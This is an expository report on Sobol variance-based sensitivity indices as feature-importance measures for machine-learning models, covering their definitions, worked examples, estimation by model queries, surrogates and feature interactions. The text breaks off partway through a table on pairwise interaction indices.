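# Sobol indices as feature importance for machine-learning models, compared with Gini and permutation importance

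## What does a Sobol index measure?

Sobol indices are numbers between 0 and 1 that divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. In a model with two inputs, for example, one might account for 60% of the variance, the other for 25%, and their interaction for the remaining 15%. The indices belong to sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its output. The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' (1926–2025) introduced them in 1990 to study mathematical models, and engineers and environmental scientists began using them to analyse computer simulations. Researchers now also apply them to machine-learning models, where the inputs are features (the columns of a data table) and the output is a prediction.

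This report compares Sobol indices with two feature scores from machine learning. Gini importance is the total reduction in impurity (roughly, how mixed the responses are within a branch) from a tree ensemble's splits on a feature. Permutation importance is the rise in prediction error when an analyst shuffles one feature's values across the rows of the data.

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, distinguish three senses in which a feature can be important: changing it might change the real outcome, removing it might make predictions less accurate, or changing it might change the prediction a lot. A feature can be important in one sense but not the others. Sobol indices, when applied to a fitted model, measure importance in the third sense, by how much the prediction changes.

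### A model with random inputs

A fitted model might predict the price of a house from its floor area, its age and its distance from the city centre. We call its prediction function f. The definitions below use only the outputs that f returns for chosen inputs, so they are the same whether f is a neural network or a forest of a thousand trees. People call a model treated this way a black box.

Suppose the inputs X = (X1, ..., Xd) are random. In a simulation, this randomness usually represents uncertainty about the inputs, such as a poorly measured physical constant, while in machine learning it more often represents variation among the cases the model is used on. The output f(X) is then also random, with a mean and a variance, Var(f(X)), which is the average squared distance from that mean. Sobol indices describe where this variance comes from.

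Defining a Sobol index also requires the conditional expectation E[f(X)|Xj], which is the average prediction when feature j has a known value and the other features still vary. An example is the average predicted price over all houses of 90 square metres. The conditional expectation is a function of Xj. Floor area by itself accounts for much of the variation in predictions if the average price climbs steeply with it, and for none if the average stays flat.

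These indices describe the model f, which may differ from the regression function m, the true average of the response Y given the features. If a model ignores the age of a house, age has an index of zero when the inputs are independent, however much age matters to buyers. Mase and colleagues point out that f is easier to study than m, because anyone can query f on a computer, while learning about m takes real-world data. Some papers apply the same formulas to the data and divide by Var(Y), which includes noise, instead of Var(f(X)).

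### Splitting the function into pieces

The indices rest on a way of writing f as a sum of simpler functions. For three inputs it is

f(X) = f0 + f1(X1) + f2(X2) + f3(X3) + f12(X1,X2) + f13(X1,X3) + f23(X2,X3) + f123(X1,X2,X3).

The constant f0 is the overall mean, E[f(X)]. Each single-feature term, or main effect, is what remains of the conditional expectation after subtracting that mean:

fj(Xj) = E[f(X)|Xj] − f0.

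A two-feature term starts from the average of f with both features known and removes everything already assigned:

fjk(Xj,Xk) = E[f(X)|Xj,Xk] − fj(Xj) − fk(Xk) − f0.

The interaction between features j and k is the part of the output that depends on both and cannot be written as a sum of single-feature functions. Larger groups follow the same rule. Mase and colleagues describe it as attributing to a group only what no smaller group inside it can explain, then averaging over the features outside the group. The last term is whatever remains of f after the other terms are subtracted, so the terms always sum exactly to f. With d features there are 2^d terms, which is more than a million for twenty features.

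The decomposition becomes useful when the inputs are independent, because its terms are then uncorrelated with one another. This is because each term averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. For f12, we can check this by averaging over X2 with X1 held fixed. The average of E[f(X)|X1,X2] is E[f(X)|X1], which equals f0 + f1(X1) by the definition above. Subtracting f0 and f1 cancels both, leaving −E[f2(X2)|X1]. If X2 is independent of X1, knowing X1 changes nothing about X2, so this is minus the plain average of f2, which is zero. The same argument works for larger groups of inputs.

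Now multiply two different terms together, say f1 and f12. One of them contains an input that the other lacks, here X2. Average over that input first. The term without it acts as a constant, the term with it averages to zero, and so the product averages to zero. Zero-mean quantities whose product averages to zero have no covariance, and the variance of a sum of such quantities is the sum of their variances:

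Var(f(X)) = V1 + V2 + V3 + V12 + V13 + V23 + V123,

where each V is the variance of the matching term. Independence also makes the decomposition unique, as *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) notes. With correlated inputs the leftover −E[f2(X2)|X1] generally does not vanish, and the tidy sum breaks down.

Mase and colleagues trace the decomposition behind Sobol indices to the analysis of variance that Ronald Fisher and Winifred Mackenzie used for tables of experimental results in 1923. Hoeffding (1948), in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, studied when averages of a function over all selections of a few observations from a sample follow a bell curve. Sobol' used the decomposition in a 1969 book on numerical integration. He brought it to sensitivity analysis in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990),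 which combined a theorem about the decomposition with a random-sampling algorithm for groups of variables. The English translation appeared in 1993, the date most papers cite. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (2001), Sobol' called the indices themselves "more or less evident" and said the breakthrough was the algorithm, which needs only values of f.

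### First-order, closed and total indices

Dividing each V by the total variance turns it into a share. The first-order index of feature j is the share belonging to its main effect:

Sj = Var(E[f(X)|Xj]) / Var(f(X)).

Sj is also the expected proportional drop in the variance of f(X) from learning only the value of feature j. The law of total variance splits Var(f(X)) into Var(E[f(X)|Xj]) and E[Var(f(X)|Xj)]. The second term is the average variance that remains once Xj is known, so the first is the expected drop, and Sj is that drop divided by Var(f(X)).

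A closed index does the same for a group u of features:

closed index of u = Var(E[f(X)|Xu]) / Var(f(X)).

The closed Sobol index of a group of features is the share of output variance due to their main effects and all interactions among them. For features 1 and 2, the index is (V1 + V2 + V12) / Var(f(X)). It excludes interactions with features outside the group, such as one between features 1 and 3.

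The total index takes the opposite stance towards interactions and counts every one in which the feature takes part. Homma and Saltelli (1996), in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*, introduced it within Sobol's framework. Write X-j for all the features except j. Then

Tj = E[Var(f(X)|X-j)] / Var(f(X)),

the share of variance left, on average, when every feature except j is known. Knowing X-j accounts for all the terms that do not involve feature j, so what is left is the sum of all the terms that do. With three features, T1 = (V1 + V12 + V13 + V123) / Var(f(X)), and in general Tj equals one minus the closed index of X-j.

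With independent inputs, Sj never exceeds Tj, and the difference is the share of the variance that feature j contributes through interactions. The first-order indices add up to at most 1, and reach 1 only if f is additive, meaning a sum of single-feature functions. The total indices add up to at least 1, because an interaction between two features counts toward both of their totals. Computing every Sj and Tj gives 2d numbers, while the full decomposition has 2^d − 1. According to *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022), sensitivity studies generally stop at those two sets.

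### A worked example

Let f = X1 + X2·X3, with three independent inputs that each have mean 0 and variance 1.

The overall mean f0 is 0, since X1 averages to zero and the average of X2·X3 is the product of two zero averages. With X1 known, the product still averages to zero, so f1 = X1. With X2 known, the average of f is 0 + X2·0 = 0, so f2 = 0, and f3 = 0 for the same reason. For the pair X2, X3, E[f(X)|X2,X3] = X2·X3, and since f0, f2 and f3 are all zero, f23 = X2·X3. The remaining terms are zero. The variance of X1 is 1. The variance of X2·X3 is the average of X2² times the average of X3², which is also 1. The total variance is therefore 2, half from the main effect of X1 and half from the interaction between X2 and X3.

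The first-order indices are 0.5 for X1 and 0 for both X2 and X3. The total indices are 0.5 for all three. The closed index of {X2, X3} is 0.5, although both variables have first-order indices of 0. The closed index of {X1, X2} is also 0.5, all of it due to X1.

X2 affects the output, but its first-order index is zero because learning X2 doesn't reduce the variance on average. At X2 = 0 the function reduces to X1, with variance 1. At X2 = 3 it becomes X1 + 3·X3, with variance 10, five times the original variance. Averaged over the values X2 can take, the conditional variance is 1 + E[X2²] = 2, the same as the original variance. For the total index, if X1 and X3 are known, the output varies only through X2, with variance X3², which averages to 1. Dividing by the original variance of 2 gives a total index of 0.5.

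A similar pattern appears in a less artificial model. Saltelli, Tarantola and colleagues (2004) analyse the return on a portfolio of three hedged investments in *Sensitivity Analysis in Practice*. The portfolio's return is the sum, over the three investments, of the quantity held (C) times the return per item (P). All six inputs are uncertain, and every P has mean zero. Their estimates are as follows.

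| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Return per item, investment s | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Return per item, investment t | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Return per item, investment j | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Quantity held, investment s | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Quantity held, investment t | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Quantity held, investment j | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Sum | 0.66 | 1.43 |

The quantities have no first-order effect for the same reason as X2 above: they multiply something that averages to zero. Together they still take part in 34% of the variance. (The model has only two-way interactions, so the totals ought to sum to 0.66 plus twice 0.34, or 1.34. The published 1.43 reflects sampling error in the estimates.)

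### Which input to pin down, and which to leave fixed

Sensitivity analysts keep two indices because the right one depends on how the result will be used. Saltelli (2002), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Importance Assessment*, remarks that experts who use different measures may rank the same inputs differently when they don't state the purpose of the analysis.

One use of Sobol indices is to decide which uncertain input to determine first. Suppose each input has a true but unknown value, and finding out any of them takes the same effort. How much the output variance would fall depends on the value found, and as the worked example showed, the variance may even rise. An analyst can therefore average over the possible values and choose the input with the largest expected reduction, which is the one with the largest first-order index. Researchers call this factor prioritisation. For a machine-learning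 model, the nearest equivalent is probably choosing which missing measurement to collect.

Factor fixing has a different purpose, which is to simplify the model by finding inputs that can be held constant with little loss. The first-order index is misleading here. The three quantities in the portfolio have first-order indices of zero, yet fixing them would affect a third of the variance. The total index is the right index to use, because a total index of zero means that the output does not depend on the input, either alone or in combination with others.

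Sobol' backed this up with an error bound. The error from freezing an input, or a group of inputs, at some value is the average squared gap between f and its frozen version, divided by Var(f(X)). This error is never smaller than the total index of the frozen inputs. If the frozen value is drawn at random from the inputs' own distribution, the error is less than three times the total index with probability at least one half. To see why, fix the other inputs and average the squared gap over the distribution of the frozen ones. The result is the variance of f over that distribution plus the squared distance between the frozen output and the mean of f. After averaging over the other inputs and dividing by Var(f(X)), the variance term equals the total index. The squared-distance term cannot be negative, which gives the lower bound, and its average over random frozen values is also the total index.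 The average error is therefore twice the total index, so much larger errors must be rare. In the worked example, freezing X3 at z gives an error of (1 + z²)/2. The minimum is 0.5 at z = 0, where the interaction disappears and f becomes X1.

First-order and total indices can rank inputs very differently, as they do in a benchmark called Level E, which simulates the radiation dose that people would receive from buried nuclear waste 100,000 years from now. It has twelve uncertain inputs. Saltelli reports first-order indices of 0.18, 0.04 and 0.02 for the top three and negligible values for the rest. The total indices of the same three are 0.86, 0.64 and 0.51, and one of the inputs with a negligible first-order index has a total index of 0.49. Learning the value of the top input would still reduce the output variance more than learning any other single input, but the expected reduction is only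 18%.

Closed indices are most useful when the aim is to reduce variance by a set amount. In Level E, the top two inputs have a closed index of 0.32, so knowing both is not enough to cut the variance by 40%. Adding the third input passes the target easily, because an interaction among all three accounts for 23% of the variance by itself. First-order indices would not have revealed this. Saltelli concedes that an analyst who considers inputs one at a time accepts the risk of missing interactions altogether.

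### The index depends on the input distribution

A Sobol index depends on both the model and the distribution of its inputs, so changing either can reverse a ranking of features.

If f = X1 + X2 and the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed over ranges of equal width, each input has a Sobol index of 0.5 because it contributes half the output variance. A uniform variable on a range of width w has variance w²/12, so doubling the range of X2 quadruples its variance. The index of X1 then falls to 0.2 and that of X2 rises to 0.8, although the function is the same and a unit step in either input still moves the output by one unit.

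This distinguishes Sobol indices from local sensitivity, which uses the slope of f at a chosen point. Saltelli and colleagues also analyse the portfolio with the quantities held constant at 300 each, so that the return has the same slope in all three investments. The investments have standard deviations of 4, 2 and 1, so their variance shares are 76%, 19% and 5%. For someone worried about risk, the shares are surely the more sensible measure, since a steep slope adds no risk if the input doesn't vary.

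How much of a function's variance counts as interaction depends on the means of the inputs as well as their spread. Suppose the mean of X2 in f = X1 + X2·X3 changes from 0 to 2 while its variance stays at 1. The product then equals 2·X3 + (X2 − 2)·X3, where the first term is a main effect with variance 4 and the second is the interaction. The total variance rises to 6, the first-order index of X3 rises from 0 to 0.67, and that of X1 falls from 0.5 to 0.17. The first-order index of X2 stays at 0.

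Mase and colleagues illustrate the point with measles. In their example, nobody catches it without exposure, but 90% of exposed people without immunity do, as do 3% of exposed people who have been vaccinated. (The 3% is an official American figure, and the others are assumptions.) Exposure is the variable that matters when almost everyone is unexposed and not immune. If 5% of people are exposed and, independently, 5% are immune, the first-order indices for predicted risk are 0.95 for exposure and 0.002 for immunity. Raising both proportions to 95% makes immunity the variable that matters, with an index of 0.94 compared with 0.007 for exposure.

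A Sobol index depends on the distribution of the inputs, so someone has to choose a population before computing it for a machine-learning model. In a credit model, the index for income may be close to zero for a sample of people who all earn about the same and high for the country as a whole. Both values are correct for their populations, so an index reported without its input distribution is nearly impossible to interpret.

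### Two fields, two sets of measures

Machine learning mostly did not adopt these definitions early, despite their generality. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) write in *Position Paper* that machine learning "evolved largely independent of" sensitivity analysis, and they call for bringing the two fields together. They attribute the separation partly to the low visibility of sensitivity analysis. That field grew out of the design of experiments and took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, as computing power became available, but its literature is scattered across hydrology, engineering, economics and other disciplines. Machine-learning researchers ended up rebuilding parts of it. For example, partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, plots the average prediction against one feature, and for independent features that curve is f0 + fj from the decomposition above.

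The two fields also began with different kinds of models. A simulation usually encodes known processes, and its user can run it at any combination of inputs and often has good reason to treat them as independent. A machine-learning model is fitted to data whose features depend on one another, and Scholbeck and colleagues stress that its outputs in regions without data need not reflect anything real. The data also include observed responses, so prediction error can always be computed, which probably made error-based scores such as permutation importance a natural choice.

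Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, still describe explainable AI and surrogate modelling (building cheap approximations to costly simulations) as largely distinct fields, though their survey covers far more than variance-based indices. Scholbeck and colleagues identify the consequence of this separation that most complicates comparing importance scores. Sensitivity analysts first choose the question, factor prioritisation or factor fixing, and then pick an index to suit it. In machine learning, the method often determines what "important" means, there is no agreed true importance to check it against, and scores from different methods often cannot be compared.

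## How are Sobol indices computed by querying a model?

The formulas for Sj and Tj contain averages over all possible inputs. We can calculate these averages by hand for a toy function, but for a forest or a neural network we have to estimate them by querying the model, which means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs. The standard methods assume that the features are independent and that we can sample them freely. Correlated features in a fixed dataset need different estimators, which we cover later.

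### The nested loop

A straightforward procedure follows from the definition of the first-order index. We fix feature j at a randomly drawn value, query the model at many random settings of the other features, and average the outputs to get one estimate of E[f(X)|Xj]. We then repeat this for many values of Xj and take the variance of the averages.

The procedure works, but it takes a very large number of queries. With 1,000 values of Xj and 1,000 settings of the other features for each, one feature takes a million queries and ten features take ten million. The total indices take another ten million, because they need a separate set of loops in which every feature except Xj stays fixed.

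Shortening the inner loop saves queries but biases the result. An average of only a few outputs varies between values of Xj even when the true conditional expectation is flat, and this noise inflates the estimated index. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, derive that with n inner queries, the estimate is too high by (1 − Sj)/n on average. With ten inner queries, a feature whose true index is zero would score about 0.1. The inner loop therefore has to grow with the query budget, which leaves fewer queries for the outer loop. Even with the best split, a tenfold cut in mean squared error takes about 32 times as many queries, compared with ten times as many for the paired designs that analysts normally use.

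### Two tables and one swapped column

The usual design obtains every first-order and total index from one set of queries.

1. Draw two independent random tables, A and B, each with N rows and d columns. Every row is a complete set of feature values.
2. For each feature j, copy A and replace its column j with column j of B. Call the result AB(j).
3. Query the model at every row of A, B and the d mixed tables.
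4. Estimate V = Var(f(X)) from the outputs for A and B.
5. Compare the outputs row by row, and average over the N rows:

Tj ≈ average of [f(A) − f(AB(j))]² / (2V)

Sj ≈ 1 − average of [f(B) − f(AB(j))]² / (2V)

Analysts call these Jansen's formulas, after a paper from 1999.

The formula for the total index uses the difference in output between each row of A and the matching row of AB(j). The two rows agree on every feature except j, for which they have independent values. With the shared features held fixed, the two outputs are independent draws from the distribution of f(X) given X-j. The squared difference between two such draws averages twice the variance of that distribution, because the common mean cancels and each draw contributes its variance once. Half the squared difference therefore estimates Var(f(X)|X-j). Averaging over the rows also averages over X-j, which gives E[Var(f(X)|X-j)],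 the numerator of Tj.

Matching rows of B and AB(j) share only the value of feature j. By the same argument, half the squared difference between the model's outputs on these rows has mean E[Var(f(X)|Xj)], the average variance that remains once Xj is known. Subtracting this from V leaves Var(E[f(X)|Xj]), the numerator of Sj.

Swapping a column assumes that the inputs are independent. If floor area and number of rooms are correlated, swapping one of them can produce a flat of 30 square metres with eight rooms, and the mixed rows no longer follow the distribution of X.

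The earlier example, f = X1 + X2·X3, shows the formulas at work. Here is one row of each table for feature 2.

| Table | X1 | X2 | X3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| AB(2) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Half the squared difference between the outputs for A and AB(2) is 4.5, and for B and AB(2) it is 12.5. Single rows are very noisy, so the estimates average over many rows. If a and b are the entries of A and B, the outputs for A and AB(2) differ by (a2 − b2)·a3, whose square averages 2 × 1 = 2. Half of that is 1, and dividing by the total variance of 2 gives T2 = 0.5. The outputs for B and AB(2) differ by (b1 − a1) + b2·(b3 − a3), whose square averages 2 + 2 = 4. Half of that is 2, and subtracting its ratio to the total variance from 1 gives S2 = 0. Both indices match the values from the definitions.

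If the three inputs are normally distributed and N is 1,000, the standard error is about 0.04 for T2 and 0.05 for S2. Halving either error takes four times as many rows.

Each of the tables A and B and the d mixed tables requires N queries, for a total of N(d + 2). With N = 1,000 and d = 10, that is 12,000 queries, compared with twenty million for the nested loop. An analyst who wants only total indices can skip the queries for B and use N(d + 1), or 11,000. Indices for pairs of features need further mixed tables and so require more queries. Most fitted models can make 12,000 predictions in seconds. The number of queries becomes a problem when d is in the thousands or each query takes minutes, as it can in a large simulation.

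### Why small indices can come out negative

An estimated Sobol index can be negative, even though the true index cannot, because Jansen's first-order formula subtracts one noisy number from another. When the true index is zero, as for X2 above, the estimate is negative in roughly half of runs. An estimate of −0.03 with a standard error of 0.05 indicates a true index close to zero.

Jansen's total-index formula averages squared changes in the model's output, so its estimates cannot be negative. If the model does not use a feature, swapping that feature's column never changes the output, so the estimate is exactly zero at any sample size.

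Other formulas use products instead of squared differences. If two outputs share some inputs and are otherwise independent, their covariance equals the variance that the shared inputs explain. An analyst can therefore estimate this variance by averaging the products of the paired outputs and subtracting the squared mean. Zhang and Chen warn that when the index is small, this subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and the error can be larger than the result. For indices below about 0.1, they recommend an estimator by Art Owen. It multiplies differences between outputs, so large common terms cancel before the multiplication, but it needs four outputs per row instead of two.

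The size of the problem depends on the formula. An early product formula for the total index, from Homma and Saltelli, uses only table A to estimate the mean. As a result, adding a constant to every prediction changes the estimated index but not the true one. If house-price predictions average six standard deviations above zero and N = 1,000, this flaw alone adds a typical error of about 0.08 to the estimate of a total index of 0.1. Subtracting the average prediction from every output before applying the formula removes most of this error.

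### Which formula for the total index?

Many formulas exist for the total index, and the results of comparing them on one or two test functions may depend more on those functions than on the formulas. To reduce this dependence, *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) compared eight estimators in 18,432 simulations with randomised test conditions. Each simulation used a randomly drawn number of inputs (3 to 100), number of queries (10 to 1,000), input distribution and sampling method. Its test function was a random combination of ten simple curves, some of them periodic or discontinuous, with products of two and three inputs added to create interactions.

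Four estimators ranked the inputs well, with a median correlation of about 0.9 between estimated and true ranks. They were Jansen's, one that Janon and Monod developed separately, one by Azzini and Rosati, and one by Razavi and Gupta. Three others, including Homma and Saltelli's, had a median correlation of about 0.35, and the last had about 0.2. The weak estimators sometimes reversed the true order. In many of those cases, a large share of their estimates were negative, even though a total index cannot be negative.

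Razavi and Gupta's estimator was among the best at ranking the inputs but among the worst at recovering the values of the indices, because it overestimated all of them at the settings used. Jansen's, Janon and Monod's, and Azzini and Rosati's estimators did well at both.

Even with only 2 to 20 queries per input, Jansen's formula had a rank correlation of about 0.9, and from 40 to 60 queries per input its rankings were almost perfect. These results may be slightly biased in its favor, because the random test functions had no known indices and Puy and colleagues used a larger run of the same formula, with 2,048 rows per table, as the truth. This bias seems unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 0.9 against 0.35, especially since two unrelated formulas did equally well.

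### Better-spread points and error bars

Random points leave clumps and gaps. Quasi-random sequences fill the space more evenly because each new point falls where earlier points are sparse. Sobol' also published the best-known of these sequences, in 1967, more than twenty years before the indices. To use it, the analyst generates a single table with 2d columns, then uses the first d as A and the rest as B. Running the same d-column sequence twice would produce two identical tables, so swapping columns between them would change nothing.

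In the simulations by Puy and colleagues, quasi-random points brought seven of the eight estimators closer to the true indices. The choice between random and quasi-random points accounted for between 17% and about 30% of the variance in the estimators' errors. However, Puy and colleagues cite earlier work in which plain random sampling did better on models with strong high-order interactions. Jansen's formula with quasi-random points has become a common choice. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) uses it to score the regions of an image.

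Latin hypercube sampling, an older alternative, divides each input's range into N equally likely intervals and puts one point in each. Zhang and Chen prove that, for two paired estimators, it does not change how fast the error shrinks as N grows, though other work has found that it lowers the variance.

Analysts usually estimate error bars with the bootstrap, which requires no new model queries. They draw N row numbers at random with replacement, keep the outputs that belong to each row together, and recompute the index. After a few hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the recomputed values serves as a 95% interval. Quasi-random rows are not independent draws, so the interval is only rough for them, and it is safer to repeat the whole calculation with freshly scrambled sequences.

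These intervals cover only the error from using a finite number of rows to estimate the indices of a fixed model. Retraining the model on new data would produce a different f with different indices, and querying the original model can't show how much they would differ.

### Using samples that already exist

The analyst can still estimate first-order indices from a stored batch of inputs and outputs, or when the inputs cannot be set, because a large sample contains many rows with nearly the same value of Xj.

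The binning method divides the range of Xj into bins, computes the variance of the outputs in each bin, and averages these variances, weighting each bin by its share of the rows. This average estimates E[Var(f(X)|Xj)]. Dividing it by V and subtracting the result from 1 gives Sj. The same N rows are used for every feature, so the number of queries no longer depends on d.

Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2020), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, do without bins. They adapt a correlation coefficient that the statistician Sourav Chatterjee based on ranks. Sort the rows by Xj and multiply each output by the next one in the sorted order, pairing the last with the first. Then

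Sj ≈ (average product − squared mean of the outputs) / V.

When the sample is sorted by Xj, neighbouring points have almost the same Xj but unrelated values of the other inputs, so they can replace the matching rows of B and AB(j).

In a 2026 version of the paper, Gamboa and colleagues compared the rank estimator with a paired design on a function with six inputs, using a budget of 700 queries. The paired design split the queries into seven tables of 100 rows, while the rank estimator used all 700 rows for every index. For the most important input, the typical error was about 0.03 with the rank estimator and 0.10 with the paired design. The gap widens as inputs are added. With 99 inputs and 1,000 queries, the paired design has only ten rows per table.

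The 2026 version also proves that the rank estimates approximately follow a normal distribution around the true index in large samples, which allows confidence intervals. The proof assumes that the output changes smoothly with Xj. A forest's predictions change in steps, so the theorem does not cover them, although the estimator may still work well for forests.

Both methods estimate only first-order indices. Estimating a total index would require rows that nearly agree on all features but one, and such rows are rare when there are many features.

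### More than 10,000 inputs

*Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Portone, Debusschere and colleagues, 2025) applies binning to neural networks with more than 10,000 inputs. The inputs are the networks' weights, not dataset features. Analogue chips can run a network on little energy by storing each weight as an electrical conductance, but the stored values contain random errors. Programming a conductance more precisely takes more energy, so it helps to know which weights matter most. Nobody can choose the errors, which rules out column swapping.

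Storing the samples also takes a lot of memory. Portone and colleagues tested two networks, and for the larger one, an image classifier with 174,128 weights, 10,000 samples fill about 13 gigabytes. They therefore process the samples as a stream. A small first batch fixes the edges of the bins. The program then stores only a count, a mean and a sum of squared deviations for each bin, updates them with every new batch, and discards the batch. In their tests, a first batch with two samples per bin gave indices about as accurate as a much larger first batch did.

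With so many inputs, noise around zero becomes a serious problem. On a test function with 1,000 inputs, the true first-order indices sum to 0.35. Estimates from 1,000 samples summed to 4.37 after the negative ones were discarded, because negative errors no longer offset the hundreds of small positive ones. Portone and colleagues instead use the spread of the negative estimates to measure the noise, since true indices are never negative. They mirror these values about zero, compute the standard deviation, and keep only indices more than four standard deviations above zero. The retained indices summed to 0.18 with 1,000 samples and 0.29 with 100,000. The rule is deliberately cautious and discards some real effects.

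In a network that detects bright spots in satellite images, 209 of 10,696 weights passed this test, and the ten largest indices summed to 0.52. In the image classifier, 1,205 weights passed after 750,000 samples, but their indices summed to 0.28. Portone and colleagues expect that interactions account for much of the remaining variance.

The paper also found a fault in earlier methods, which gave every bin the same number of rows. For an input with a bell-shaped distribution, this makes the outermost bins very wide. If the conditional expectation changes a lot across a wide bin, the method counts that change as variance that Xj does not explain, so the index comes out too low.

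For example, suppose f = X², with X normally distributed, so that the true index is 1. With 50 equally likely bins, the outermost bin on each side covers everything beyond about 2.05 standard deviations. The variation of X² within those two bins alone lowers the estimate to about 0.94. More data would not reduce this bias, because the bins stay just as wide. Portone and colleagues saw the same effect in a test function with a squared term, where a clear bias remained at 100,000 samples.

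Bins of equal width reduced the bias in their tests because few rows fall in the problematic outer bins, so those bins get little weight. Narrower bins would also reduce the bias, but the variance estimates would be noisier with fewer rows per bin. The best choice of bins depends on where the conditional expectation changes fastest, which the analyst usually does not know. Plotting the output against each input is a sensible first check.

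### Surrogates for expensive models

When each query takes minutes or hours, analysts often fit a surrogate, a fast approximation of the model, to a few hundred runs and compute the indices from it. Polynomial chaos and Gaussian processes are the two classic kinds of surrogate.

Polynomial chaos approximates f by a weighted sum of polynomials in the inputs. The polynomials are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero under the input distribution. The variance of the sum is therefore the sum of the variances of its terms, as in the Sobol decomposition, and the indices can be computed from the coefficients without sampling. Each non-constant term k contributes ck²·qk to the variance, where ck is the coefficient of polynomial k and qk is the average square of that polynomial. The first-order index of feature j is the sum of the contributions from terms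 that contain only Xj, divided by the sum of all contributions. The total index has the same denominator but counts every term that contains Xj.

The function X1 + X2·X3 is already such an expansion when its inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. It has two terms, each with coefficient 1 and average square 1, so each contributes half the variance.

The number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of inputs. Polynomials up to degree five have 126 terms for four inputs, 3,003 for ten and more than 96 million for a hundred, so the method suits smooth functions of a few inputs. For example, *From Heat Stress to Perception* (Hammoud, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximated three standard measures of heat stress as functions of air temperature, humidity, wind speed and radiation. Polynomials of degree five, fitted with a penalty that pushes unneeded coefficients to zero,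 reproduced the measures with a relative error of about 0.5%.

A Gaussian process starts with a probability distribution over possible functions, usually one that favours smooth functions. Conditioning on the runs narrows this distribution to functions that pass through or near the observed outputs. These functions differ little near a run and more as the distance from any run grows. The analyst can then apply the column-swapping design to the average function or, for some input distributions, use exact formulas.

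### How surrogate error enters the index

An index computed from a surrogate describes the surrogate rather than the original model. If the surrogate misses part of the function, that part's variance is missing from both the numerator and the denominator, and the indices of the remaining features increase. Querying the surrogate more times does not correct this error. For example, a polynomial chaos expansion of degree one, fitted to X1 + X2·X3, recovers X1 but misses the product. It gives X1 an index of 1 instead of 0.5, and X2 and X3 total indices of 0 instead of 0.5.

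Gaussian processes can express this uncertainty. The analyst draws many functions from the fitted process, instead of using only the average function, and computes the indices of each. The spread of the results gives an interval. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) describes the same approach for Bayesian surrogates in general, in which each sample of the surrogate's parameters yields its own set of indices. But the interval depends on the surrogate's assumptions. If the true function has a jump and the process is biased towards smooth curves, all the draws may give similar but wrong indices.

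In *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, Vannucci (2026) analyses the error when the surrogate is a machine-learning model f fitted to data. The model f approximates the regression function m, whose first-order index is the target. Vannucci splits the error of the estimated index into a part from the gap between f and m and a part from averaging over a finite number of points. More queries shrink only the second part. With independent features, the estimate converges to the true index if the mean squared error of f goes to zero as the training data grow.

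Vannucci tested three kinds of model on the Ishigami function, a standard benchmark in which X3 acts only through an interaction with X1. Each model had 1,000 training points, and the figures are averages over 500 repetitions.

| Input | True first-order index | Neural network | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.314 | 0.324 | 0.432 | 0.335 |
| X2 | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.380 | 0.426 |
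| X3 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

The neural network and the boosted trees give estimates close to the true values. The forest overstates the index of X1 by 0.118, about six times the standard deviation of its estimates across repetitions, so sampling noise cannot explain the gap. Vannucci reports that all three models rank the inputs correctly, but the forest's averages put X1 above X2, the reverse of the true order. The forest probably overstates X1 because it smooths away part of the interaction and part of the effect of X2, which lowers the total variance and raises the share of X1.

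Vannucci also increased the number of training points from 200 to 2,000. The error fell for all three models, most clearly for the neural network and the boosted trees, but the forest kept some bias. This bias doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how the forest itself makes predictions, because 0.432 may be an accurate index for the forest, which can be queried directly.

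## How are interactions between features measured?

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. *Analyze Additive and Interaction Effects via Collaborative Trees* (Chi, 2024) gives an example from reptile embryos, whose sex can depend on incubation temperature. In three of five selected species, the share of females rises with temperature along almost the same curve. The other two show different patterns, so the effect of temperature depends on the species.

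First-order and total indices show how much of a model's variance comes from interactions, but not which features interact. Identifying them requires a separate index for each group of features. The definitions below assume independent inputs.

### Pairwise and higher-order indices

The pairwise index of features j and k is the share of output variance that belongs to their interaction. The closed index of the pair covers both main effects and the interaction, so subtracting the first-order indices leaves the interaction alone:

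Sjk = closed index of {j, k} − Sj − Sk.

To measure the interaction among three features, we subtract their three first-order indices and three pairwise indices from the closed index of the trio. For a larger group, we likewise subtract the indices of all its smaller subgroups, including single features, from its closed index. All the first-order and interaction indices add up to 1.

Take the model f = 4·X1·X2, with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1. Its mean is 1. Averaging over X2, which has mean 1/2, gives E[f(X)|X1] = 2·X1, so the main effect of X1 is 2·X1 − 1. By symmetry, the main effect of X2 is 2·X2 − 1. Subtracting the mean and both main effects from f leaves the interaction:

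f12 = 4·X1·X2 − 2·X1 − 2·X2 + 1 = (2·X1 − 1)(2·X2 − 1).

Each main effect has variance 4 × 1/12 = 1/3. The interaction is the product of two independent factors with mean zero and variance 1/3, so its variance is 1/9.

| Term | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of X1 | 1/3 | 3/7 |
| Main effect of X2 | 1/3 | 3/7 |
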